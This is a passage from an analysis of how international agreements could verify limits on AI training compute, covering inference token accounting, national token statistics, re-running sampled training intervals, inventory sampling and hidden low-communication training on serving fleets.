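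The H20 estimates show why the declaration should include the type of chip. The same traffic would have taken more than three times as long on H20s as on H100s. But an H20 has about 15 per cent of an H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so an unexplained H20-hour could do much less training. A verifier who adds up unexplained hours across different types of chip should convert them into FLOP.

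DeepSeek generated about 1,070 output tokens a second per chip, averaged over all its serving chips, including those that only read prompts. At that rate and with the same mix of traffic, the ten trillion output tokens a day in the earlier example would need about 108,000 H800s. Newer chips or better software could reduce that number severalfold, so a fleet of either 20,000 or 100,000 chips would be plausible.

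### Nights and idle chips

DeepSeek used all its servers for inference when demand peaked during the day, and moved some to research and training at night, when demand was low. If the 278 servers used at the peak were available for all 24 hours, inference left about 1,230 server-hours free, or 18 per cent of the total.

At 40 per cent utilisation, these hours could supply 1.4 × 10²² FLOP a day, just above the level where the MIRI draft begins to require approval. The same share of the reference fleet would supply 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day, enough to pass the draft's general ceiling in less than two days and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. A state could really need every chip at eight in the evening and still have this much capacity unused over the whole day.

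DeepSeek's account doesn't break down the night-time work any further, and its token counts can't be used to do so. The counts show how many hours went into serving, but the remaining hours could have gone into small experiments, lawful fine-tuning or part of a large run.

Other operators have chips that sit mostly idle at all hours, ready for requests. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Alibaba Cloud's model marketplace, 94.1 per cent of 779 models received only 1.35 per cent of the requests. Keeping those models available took 17.7 per cent of about 30,000 GPUs, or roughly 5,300. If these GPUs had handled as many requests each as the others, about 340 would have been enough. A verifier who converted requests into chips at that rate would therefore be unable to account for some 5,000 chips that were only being kept ready for requests.

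A national service could easily have the same problem, with separate fine-tuned models for courts, hospitals, schools and minority languages. Xiang and colleagues addressed it by letting several models share a GPU and switching between them even in the middle of an answer. This cut the number of GPUs for the models in their deployment from 1,192 to 213. An agreement could require such sharing and have the state switch off the chips it no longer needed. Some reserve would have to remain, because even the popular models in the study had short bursts of requests that exceeded their reserved capacity.

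Better demand forecasts also reduce the capacity that inference needs. *SageServe* (2025) used a week of real Microsoft traffic, with more than 10 million requests, to test a system that adjusts capacity to expected demand. The system reduced GPU-hours by 25 per cent. It also allows the operator to rent out the surplus, so a verifier would need to know who rented it and for what.

### National token totals

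China publishes the best-known national figures. The National Data Administration counted just over 1 trillion tokens a day at the start of 2025, 100 trillion at the end of the year and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to the Fujian government (2026). The 2025 total in CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) averages 58 trillion a day, which is consistent with that rise.

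The later figures fit less well. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) puts daily use in June 2026 above 500 trillion, more than three and a half times the March figure. Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026) attributes a similar number to a state research academy and calls it nearly four times the December 2025 level. It would be five times the official 100 trillion. Global Times' *China's daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) says a government-backed report still used the March figure in November.

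Annual estimates don't settle the matter. The Standard's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast from China Telecom's research institute. If use had merely stayed at 500 trillion tokens a day from July, the second half of the year would account for 92 quadrillion. That would leave 44 trillion a day for the first half, less than half the official level at the start of the year. Demand may have outgrown the forecast, or the institute may count tokens differently.

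These totals can be compared only roughly with the country's chips. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) puts China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops at the end of June, or 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. If this refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 2.2 million reference chips. DeepSeek's service handled about 4,950 tokens a second per chip, counting prompts and answers. At that rate, 500 trillion tokens a day would need about 1.2 million chips, a little over half the national capacity, and 140 trillion would need 15 per cent of it.

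But Xinhua doesn't specify the number format. The H800 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so if the national figure refers to that format, it represents half as many chips. Serving would then need 30 per cent of them based on the March total, or slightly more than all of them based on the June total. Xinhua also gives a utilisation rate of 71.4 per cent for the country's computing facilities. If that rate applied to the AI chips, the unused capacity alone would equal more than six reference fleets.

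The totals can still help check whether a claim is plausible. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI in June, so 500 trillion tokens a day would be about 700,000 per user. That seems far too high for ordinary conversation alone, but the total also includes use by companies and by agents that reread long documents. Xinhua's *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026) describes a Beijing resident whose phone company sells him an AI agent and 50 million tokens a month, or about 1.7 million a day.

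These statistics were not designed to verify a treaty. TechNode explains that the June figure measures total processing, not the number of models or users. In November 2026, the National Data Administration was still planning better standards for measuring and billing tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *China Plans To Strengthen AI Token Standards In Computing Push*. A treaty would have to define its own unit and require separate counts of new prompts, cached prompts and output for each model.

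### Narrowing the range

The biggest improvement would probably come from measuring the declared model on the operator's own chips, with its usual software and at the speed its users receive. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* describes a suitable method, which is to run the model on real hardware while gradually raising the number of simultaneous requests. This shows how total throughput changes with response speed, so the verifier could look up the throughput at the declared service's speed. The test prompts would have to match the real ones in length and in the share that comes from the cache.

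An operator who wants to keep more chips for other work has a reason to perform badly in such a test. The verifier could compare the result with the best published rate for the same chip, but an honest operator may fall well short of it. On a GB300, an operator still using the DeepSeek software from six months earlier would seem to have 64 per cent of its chips unaccounted for. A reasonable rule might allow a shortfall that the operator can explain, and require a new test every few months. MLCommons is also preparing a benchmark for services under real traffic, MLPerf Endpoints, which NVIDIA expects to be auditable.

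The verifier could check the token totals by measuring the traffic entering and leaving the site. At Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two bytes per token, ten trillion output tokens a day come to only about 230 MB a second for the entire service. Metering wouldn't require reading anyone's messages, but encryption and web pages add data, so converting bytes to tokens needs calibration. Metering would also miss tokens that never leave the site, such as the hidden reasoning that some models generate before they answer. The verifier would still depend on the operator's logs for those.

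Hourly declarations would be much better than monthly ones. Ten per cent of the fleet's capacity over a 30-day month equals three days of the whole fleet, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. An operator that declared only a monthly total could use all of that for training over a long weekend. With hourly figures, the service would have to disappear from the records for three days, and its users would notice. The verifier could also check that chips released at night go back to serving in the morning, and compare each hour with the power readings. The log that Dean and Larsen propose would already contain the times needed. Hourly figures would help much less against a run that took the same 10 per cent of the fleet around the clock.

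### Requests from the operator itself

Accurate token counts don't show who sent the requests, and an operator can send requests to its own service. The sender matters for several reasons, even though chips that are really answering requests can't be training at the same moment.

Requests vary enormously in how much computation they need. A repeated prompt served mostly from the cache adds thousands of tokens to the total but takes very little computation, so an operator can use artificial traffic to account for far more chip-hours than that traffic uses. Counting cached tokens separately reduces this problem, and proof that a named model produced an answer would help guard against the substitution of a model that needs less computation.

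A state could also use artificial demand to justify a fleet that its population doesn't need. The requests would account for the fleet's capacity as long as they continued, but the state could stop them at any time and use the chips for a prohibited run. If the demand were real, freeing those chips would mean taking the service away from people who rely on it.

The answers may also be useful for training. Dean and Larsen count answers generated for reinforcement learning as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. If a state labelled such work as public service, part of a training run would be missing from the run's total.

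Much of an operator's own traffic is legitimate. Engineers test new versions, and automatic monitors check conversations for misuse. In a state-run service, operator and customer are harder to tell apart because ministries, hospitals and schools also belong to the state. The agreement would have to define which of them count as outside users.

Each request normally carries an account key, but the operator issues the keys, so records held by someone else are more convincing. China's three big phone companies sell token plans and have their own lists of paying customers, although the state controls all three. Sales figures also overstate use. Global Times reports that a livestream sold 100,000 monthly memberships of an Alibaba service, equivalent to about 2 trillion tokens, but many buyers may never use their full allowance.

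A verifier could contact a random sample of users, choosing accounts in proportion to the tokens they used, and ask whether they recognise the activity on their account. If 300 checks found no false account, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the traffic was artificial. This assumes that the people who reply are independent of the operator, which is harder to ensure when the operator is their government.

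## Prototypes: re-running samples of declared work

Token counts and customer records can explain why the serving chips were busy, but not what the state did with the chips it openly uses for training. For those chips, the verifier needs to know which weights a job started from, which data it used and which weights it produced. The verifier can check these facts, which power meters can't measure, by re-running part of the declared job.

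Re-running a sample of declared training works as a check because training is nearly deterministic. The same starting weights, data, settings and random seed (a number that fixes the software's random choices) produce almost the same new weights each time. If an operator misreports any of these, the verifier should be unable to reproduce the operator's weights.

### From transcript to re-run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea to international agreements from proof of learning, a method for showing who trained a model. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run. It contains the settings, the data in the order of use, and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights and of the optimizer's internal values. The check then goes roughly like this:

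1. Before training, the operator gives the verifier cryptographic fingerprints (hashes) of the settings and data. A hash reveals practically nothing about a large file, but the operator can't change the file later without changing the hash.
2. During training, the operator saves checkpoints at regular intervals and hands over their hashes too.
3. The verifier then chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
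4. The operator brings the real files for those intervals to a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes.
5. The cluster loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training up to the later one, and compares its own result with the operator's.

If W is the operator's later checkpoint and W′ is the cluster's version of it, the interval passes when

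‖W − W′‖ < ε,

where the left side is the distance between the two sets of weights and ε is a tolerance for numerical noise. The noise grows with the number of updates in the interval, so ε has to grow with it.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a proof of training data as any procedure that can convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. They added a way to commit to the random seed in advance, and a test that needs no retraining. The test relies on the fact that models temporarily overfit to text they have just seen, so a checkpoint should do slightly better on the batches the operator says came just before it. In experiments, their procedures caught a wide variety of false transcripts, including those produced by all the attacks then known from the proof-of-learning literature.

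That is encouraging, but nobody had proved such a procedure secure. Shavit points out that researchers had broken the original proof-of-learning method, and that a state is a harder opponent than the method was designed for, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more compute on forging a false one than the original run took. The verifier's main advantage is that it can keep some tests secret, so the operator has to commit to its records without knowing which tests will follow.

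### Telling rounding errors from lies

The check needs the tolerance ε because chips round their results, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Different software or hardware can add the same numbers in a different order. If ε is too small, accurately declared jobs fail the check, and if it is too large, jobs that include undeclared work can pass.

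Verifying inference may not require the tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran several language models with unmodified software and obtained results identical to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. The verifier has to know the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, how the operator split the model across chips, and how many requests the chip processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per forward pass. The exceptions were some programs for compressed models, in which the order of additions varied randomly.

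Exact matching would also often expose requests that the operator processed alongside the declared ones, because rounding errors depend on the batch size. But this signal fades for long prompts. Cankaya found that prefill gave the same result at any batch size when prompts were longer than about 4,000 tokens.

The verifier doesn't need the operator's type of chip either. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs, including the A100 and H100. It matched a full forward pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. An emulator could help if the two sides can't agree on which GPUs to trust, though it is presumably practical only for small samples. The experiments covered inference, so they don't show whether a large training run is equally reproducible.

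*DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical method for cases where exact matching fails. The method uses the operator's random seed to work out which token a trusted copy of the model would have chosen at each point, then measures how far the actual answer departs from those choices. In tests on models with weights compressed to 4 bits, a common way to make serving cheaper, the method used 300 output tokens and ranked a compressed model as more suspicious than the declared one over 99.9 per cent of the time. Detecting this substitution is useful because a state that declared the full model but served the compressed one could free chip-hours for other work.

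An outsider without the operator's records can use the same method by asking for answers with no random sampling and repeating the requests on a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. But the method checks only the answers the outsider receives, and a state could treat an inspector's requests differently from everyone else's.

### FlashProve and the cost of a proof

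If a state refuses to bring its adapted model to a trusted cluster, Anthropic's FlashProve prototype, released in November 2026, could replace the re-run. The operator publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights and attaches a proof to an answer. Anyone can then check, without seeing the weights, that they produced the answer.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same Llama 4 Maverick model. FlashProve, at about 110 tokens a second on one H100, would take about nine seconds. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, according to Help Net Security.

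Even so, the 72-fold overhead rose to 94-fold at the heaviest load in the tests. In the example account for the reference fleet, serving occupies 65,000 chips. Proving 1 per cent of their work at a 72-fold overhead would take another 47,000 chips, whereas re-running it would take 650. These figures are rough, partly because Anthropic compared FlashProve with the speed at which a GPU reads prompts, as Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Generating answers is slower, so the ratio could be lower for real conversations.

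FlashProve also works only with mixture-of-experts models and at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than many real conversations. The proof covers a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched that version at every position. A state would therefore have to change how its service generates answers or accept a looser check.

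Song (2026) claims in *FlashProve-Next* to have produced proofs for unmodified serving software, with random sampling and ordinary number formats. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and it is still unclear how much GPU time a large national model would need.

A proof of inference shows which model produced an output, but not how much compute went into training that model or where its weights came from. In 2023, Shavit considered cryptographic proofs too computationally demanding for large training runs, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* keeps them as a fallback in case they mature. Re-execution is more practical for declared training, although the operator has to put its secrets on the trusted cluster.

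### Tying the records to the chips

An operator could keep a flawless transcript of a job and still use some of the chips for something else. A match between the transcript and the re-run shows that the job is genuine, but the verifier also needs evidence that a particular chip was running it at a particular time.

Shavit proposed getting this evidence from the chip. At random moments, the chip's firmware would briefly pause the work, hash the weights in memory and store the result. If an inspector later picked that chip, the operator would have to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The method requires chips that run only approved firmware, and inspectors who can recognise tampering. Shavit acknowledges that many existing chips lack the necessary security features.

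In existing data centres, network taps are an alternative that can copy the data chips receive and the results the chips send. MIRI's system overview proposes using these copies to identify each forward pass and determine which hardware ran it and when. The operator therefore has to explain traffic that it cannot rewrite afterwards.

The state will worry about what else the taps send to the verifier. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests making the taps simple enough for both sides to inspect and leaving the complicated analysis to a separate verification cluster. The operator could attach its own taps to the verifier's to see every bit that leaves them and check that they behave as agreed.

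Engineers are already working on such equipment. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reported on a small group of them, apparently including Amodo, the company that built the traffic limiter for server trays. But David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools were not ready to deploy at the start of December 2026.

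### How many samples are enough

Suppose an operator hides work in a share h of all chip-hours. If the verifier draws n chip-hours at random, the chance that every one of them misses the hidden work is (1 − h)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of touching a hidden 1 per cent, the verifier needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 samples. The size of the fleet doesn't appear in the formula, so the same 299 samples would do for 1,000 chips or for a million.

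One per cent of a 30-day month on the reference fleet is 720,000 chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could supply about 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's general ceiling. The table gives the number of samples for hidden runs of different sizes, each completed within one month.

| Hidden run | Share of the month's chip-hours | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 0.096% | 3,105 |
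| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.96% | 310 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.6% | 30 |

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 96 per cent of the month, so a single sample would probably come from it. Unlike most other channels, sampling also looks practical for the lower limits. A few thousand checks a month is a lot of work, but a tiny fraction of the computation that 100,000 chips do in that time.

The formula assumes that the verifier recognises hidden work whenever a sample touches it. If a false record passes the check half the time, the effective share is halved, and the number of samples needed rises from 299 to 598. The samples also have to be independent, and the operator must not know which work will be sampled until it has committed to its records.

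Shavit's own figures, for physical inspections of chips, are less favourable because a chip takes a snapshot only every ten days on average. For a fleet with the same size and peak speed as the reference fleet, inspectors would need to examine 60 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days. For a GPT-3-sized run of 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, they would need to examine 24,300 chips a year. The guarantee applies only if a run reaches at least twice the limit, since a snapshot from before that point might show nothing unlawful.

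Shavit also estimated the staff needed to monitor 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Detecting training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

### Why the operator's job list is the wrong place to look

A hidden job is missing from the operator's list of jobs. If the verifier draws its samples from that list, h is zero and every sample can pass, however many there are. The verifier should instead draw a chip and an hour from the inventory, then ask the operator what that chip was doing. The operator must answer from records it has already committed to, and must explain any hour that has no record or whose record doesn't match the taps.

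The verifier also has to check that the operator doesn't claim one genuine job as the work of two different chips. Each record should therefore name the chips and times involved, and the records for all chips have to be consistent with each other. Re-running a job on similar hardware can help catch overstated hours, unless the operator deliberately chose slow software.

In the example account, 299 random samples would fall on average as follows:

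| Declared use | Samples | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | 194 | re-run answers with the declared model |
| Fine-tuning and continued pretraining | 15 | re-run an interval between checkpoints |
| Experiments | 15 | re-run if the operator kept the code and data |
| Idle time | 60 | power readings and network traffic |
| Failures | 15 | repair records, power readings and network traffic |

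Most of the samples test inference, so checking it matters even when the agreement limits only training. A quarter of the samples fall on chips that were supposedly idle or broken. Those chips have no declared work to re-run, so re-execution still depends on the sensors.

Fifteen samples a month are also too few to examine every declared training job, so the verifier should take a second set from the job list that includes re-runs of each large job. The verifier uses the inventory sample to look for work the operator didn't declare, and the second sample to test whether declared jobs used the starting weights and compute that the operator reported.

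### Checking a declared continued-pretraining run

If a state trained a 70-billion-parameter model on another 200 billion tokens, the run would be about the size of the largest Llama 3.1 Swallow project. At 4 million tokens per update, it would take 50,000 updates.

The verifier can check the starting weights exactly. If the state says it began with a public model, the hash of the first checkpoint's weights must match the hash of the published file. According to the workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proving which version of a model is running also appears feasible with current methods, so the verifier could track the finished model after deployment. The starting weights of a model like Solar Open 2, some of which were copied and the rest set randomly, wouldn't match any published file. The operator would need to supply the copying program and the random seed so that the cluster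 could rebuild the starting weights.

The rest of the transcript takes a lot of storage, mostly for checkpoints. With a common optimizer such as AdamW, each checkpoint needs about 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB for this model, while the text for the whole run takes less than a terabyte. Saving a checkpoint every 500 updates would take 84 TB, and re-running one interval would occupy 128 trusted reference chips for 4.6 hours. Saving one every 50 updates would cut each re-run to 27 minutes but take 840 TB. The operator could delete most of this data after the inspection.

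The run has 1,000 of the shorter intervals. If a tenth of them were false, re-running 29 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false interval, and would take the cluster about 13 hours. The cluster would also confirm the number of parameters and tokens per update. Under the 6ND rule, multiplying these two numbers by six and by the number of updates gives the run's compute, 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, without relying on the operator's electricity or chip-hour figures.

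Random re-runs are much worse at finding a single false interval. Twenty-nine of them would have a 2.9 per cent chance of hitting one false interval in a thousand, yet one is enough to hide where the final weights came from. The verifier therefore also needs tests that use little enough compute to apply everywhere. It could compare the size of the change between all neighbouring checkpoints and re-run the intervals where the change is unusual. It could also use the overfitting test from Choi and colleagues on every checkpoint. Testing a million tokens each time would take 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, less than 0.2 per cent of the training run's compute.

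Neither test is conclusive, but an operator who inserted extra training at one point would also need extra chip-hours, which the verifier has a separate chance of finding through the inventory sample.

### What the state has to reveal

National-language text may include licensed newspapers, court files or patients' letters. Under Shavit's proposal, this material enters the trusted cluster but the verifier never reads it. The cluster reports only whether the hashes matched, the re-run succeeded and the run complied with the rules. MIRI's system overview also recommends wiping the cluster's memory afterwards and repeating the calculation on several different trusted machines in case one is compromised.

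To enforce a limit on compute, the verifier mainly needs to know how much text the model processed. The content matters more if the agreement also has rules on distillation, because the verifier would then want to know whether another model wrote some of the text. A program in the cluster could compare the training data with stored answers from the national service and report only the matching share. Each extra check reveals a little more, so the two sides would probably have to agree on the checks beforehand.

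Besides the difficulty of secrecy, privacy law might require the state to delete a person's records after training, and the cluster couldn't then repeat the intervals that used them. The agreement could allow the state to keep a sealed copy until the inspection is over, which would at least limit how long the conflict with privacy law lasts.

### Recognising several jobs as one run

Shavit suggested requiring every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a short seed, to stop an operator from declaring one long run as several short ones. A declared job that started from another job's final weights would immediately fail the check.

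That rule is too strict for a state that may lawfully continue training existing models, but a modified version should work. Each declared job would have to start from one of the following:

- random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a seed;
- a public model on an agreed list, which the verifier identifies by its hash;
- a registered checkpoint from another declared job.

In the last case the jobs are linked, and their compute is added together. The fine-tuning jobs for hospitals, courts and schools would then show up either as three separate adaptations or as one run over the post-training ceiling. Re-running parts of each job would confirm the links.

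Even a tiny change to the weights produces a completely different hash, so an operator could break the match between two jobs by editing the weights in between. But the second job would then start from weights that match nothing on record, and under this rule the operator would have to declare the edit and show where the original weights came from. A model made by averaging several others has more than one parent, so the agreement would have to say whether the compute of all of them counts. Counting all of it is safer for a verifier, but it could penalise a state that averages many small, lawful adaptations.

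Reinforcement learning doesn't fit this procedure as neatly, because the operator can't commit in advance to data the model hasn't generated yet. Shavit leaves the problem open. The operator could perhaps commit to each batch of answers as soon as the model has produced it. The verifier could then re-run a sample of the answers with the recorded seeds, followed by the update that used them. Each answer would carry the hash of the checkpoint that generated it, so the verifier could link the chips that generated the answers to the training job and count their work towards the job's total.

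## Calculation and simulation: a prohibited run spread thinly over a serving fleet

Every check so far leaves some chip-hours that the verifier can't explain. An operator could use them to train a prohibited model on a small part of the fleet for months while the rest serves the public. The verifier therefore has to decide how small a hidden share of the fleet it must be able to rule out, and over what period.

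### How long a small share takes

At 40 per cent utilisation, the whole reference fleet delivers about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. A run that takes a share h of the fleet reaches a limit L after

days = L / (h × 3.5 × 10²⁴).

| Share of the fleet | Chips | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1% | 1,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
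| 5% | 5,000 | 14 hours | 6 days | 8 weeks | 19 months |
| 6% | 6,000 | 12 hours | 5 days | 7 weeks | 16 months |
| 10% | 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |

Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a verifier who can rule out any share above 1 per cent has little to worry about, because a run using a smaller share would need more than eight years to reach the limit. Under the MIRI draft's general ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same verifier could miss a run that reaches the ceiling in a month. The 6 per cent row matches the error that Larsen and Dean estimated for their audit scheme.

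By late 2026, 10²⁴ FLOP was no longer a large amount of training. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) announced an openly documented run on donated chips, with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Open Athena expected pretraining to last from early September to 1 December, and the reference fleet could match that pace with 0.8 per cent of its chips.

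The MIRI ceiling is also below the scale that much verification research addresses. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to thousands of chips used for multiple months. Even 2,000 reference chips running for two months would perform four times the computation the ceiling allows.

All these times assume 16-bit arithmetic. Chips like the H100 are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so a cautious verifier would halve the times. Disguising the run would slow it down. If the speed losses that Gargiulo and Kulp measured on single chips applied here, a run on 5 per cent of the fleet would take between 26 months and five years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 8 to 19 days to reach 10²⁴.

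### The longest run worth guarding against

A slow run can become pointless because chips and training methods improve while it continues. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from the research group Epoch AI to estimate when this happens. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. An early start gives more training time, but a later start allows better chips, better methods and a bigger budget. If these improve at a combined rate g, a run of length T achieves a result proportional to

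T × e^(−gT),

which is largest when T = 1/g. At recent rates, chips' performance per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year, the efficiency of pretraining methods threefold and training budgets 3.5-fold. The sum of the three natural logarithms is 2.67 a year, so the longest sensible run takes about 4.5 months. For a world under restrictions like the MIRI draft's, Rahman assumes annual growth of 6, 50 and 3 per cent, and the limit rises to 740 days.

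*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) assumes that a developer would accept a run of at most about 18 months. Seferis and Fist call a monitoring method effectively safe if it forces a hidden run to take three years or more. The next table gives the smallest share of the reference fleet that could reach each limit within each period.

| Longest run considered | Share that reaches 10²⁴ FLOP | Share that reaches 10²⁶ FLOP |
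|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 0.21% (210 chips) | 21% |
| 18 months | 0.053% (53 chips) | 5.3% |
| 740 days | 0.039% (39 chips) | 3.9% |
| 3 years | 0.026% (26 chips) | 2.6% |

An accounting error of 6 per cent would be tolerable under a 10²⁶ limit if AI progress continued at its present pace, because a run hidden within that error would be out of date long before it reached the limit. The same error would be too large if progress slowed as much as Rahman assumes. A treaty that slows AI development therefore makes its own verification harder, because an old run stays useful for longer.

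The 4.5-month figure is also a little too reassuring for a serving fleet, because it assumes growing budgets, and an operator who trains only on what the verifier overlooks can't simply spend more. Without budget growth, the limit is 8.5 months, and the share the verifier must rule out under a 10²⁶ limit falls from 21 to 11 per cent. The formula also describes a developer who wants the best model for the money, whereas a state that simply wants a model the treaty forbids might accept a longer run.

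Under a 10²⁴ limit, no plausible period helps much. The verifier would have to account for all but a few dozen or a few hundred of 100,000 chips, and none of the methods tested so far comes close on its own, except perhaps re-execution of random samples.

### What keeps a run from being thinner

A training run has to keep its model in memory throughout. With a common optimizer, each parameter takes about 16 bytes: 12 for the copies and running averages that a checkpoint also stores, and 4 for the working parameter and its gradient. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs about 16 TB, the full memory of 200 H100s, not counting intermediate results.

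That is close to the best model size for a frontier run. By the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, 10²⁶ FLOP is best spent on a model with roughly 900 billion parameters. But 200 chips would need 40 years to train it, so time is a tighter limit than memory. For 10²⁴ FLOP, the same rule gives a model with about 91 billion parameters, which would fit on 19 chips and take them four years to train. Memory is a tighter limit for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones, because they store all their parameters but use only some for each token. The Marin model would need about 107 H100s for its 535 billion parameters.

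The operator could in principle divide the 16 TB among all 100,000 chips, which would put only 160 MB on each. But the calculation for every token would then have to cross the network repeatedly as it passed from layer to layer, which would be extremely slow and produce the heavy traffic that a verifier looks for. Keeping a whole copy of the model on each small group of chips avoids this problem, but the copies still have to exchange updates.

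Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that an operator could make up for a limit on network traffic by training for longer. They aren't very worried, because a reasonable limit would slow training by a factor of about 100. A run on 10 per cent of the reference fleet would then take 79 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, instead of 9.5 months. But it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 9.5 months, instead of three days, so their reassurance holds only for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

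### Low-communication training by late 2026

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two uses of low-communication training that policy debates often confuse. Distributed training spreads a run across several clusters, while decentralised training relies on contributions from a community. A state training on its serving fleet would be closer to distributed training, but most of the largest demonstrations have been decentralised.

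The largest well-documented example is Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters that about 70 contributors trained over the internet. Rahman puts its training compute at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the MIRI draft's general ceiling and about 1/200 of 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing, and the developers compressed the updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality.

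0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025. Its press release cites research on the run, which it describes as peer-reviewed, and announces a new training run of the same model, this time with public weights and checkpoints. The parameter count doesn't show how much compute the first run used, so Covenant-72B is the safer reference point. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece from July, still calls a 72-billion-parameter run the record. It also describes a June run in which the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of GPUs, some in gaming computers.

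Large companies are working on the technique for their own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents Google's latest version, which lets groups of chips continue when others fail. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States with 236 times less bandwidth than synchronous training. On standard tests, the model matched one trained at a single site.

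*The Hitchhiker's Guide* reports that training ran 20 times faster than a fully asynchronous method, but ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] 구글, 학습·추론 모두 효율로 승부…AI 인프라 판 흔든다* says it was more than 20 times faster than the usual synchronous method. ZDNet Korea adds that the system can combine different generations of chips in one run. A verifier therefore can't assume that old and new chips in a mixed fleet are doing separate work.

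These results suggest that a low-communication run above 10²⁴ FLOP is well within reach, although the documented examples are smaller. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that decentralised training is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale. Epoch AI doubts that decentralised developers will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, but gathering compute is less of an obstacle for a state that already owns 100,000 accelerators.

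### A simulator for scattered chips

Rahman built a simulator to estimate what such training would cost at larger scales. The simulated conditions are harsher than those in a serving fleet. The simulated operator has many small sites, each below the MIRI draft's registration threshold of 16 H100s or their equivalent, linked by ordinary internet connections at 100 megabits a second. Training can last up to 740 days.

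The simulator multiplies the arithmetic used in training by several efficiency factors. Copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which lowers efficiency by 2 to 10 per cent in the runs Rahman considers. Compressing the updates lowers it by another 1 per cent. The largest loss usually comes from averaging the changes from many copies trained on different text, and ranges from 10 to 85 per cent. A further adjustment applies when limited memory at each site makes the model too small for the amount of training it receives.

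| Compute, as if at one site | Arithmetic that counts | Compute for an equally good model, if well planned | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 37% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
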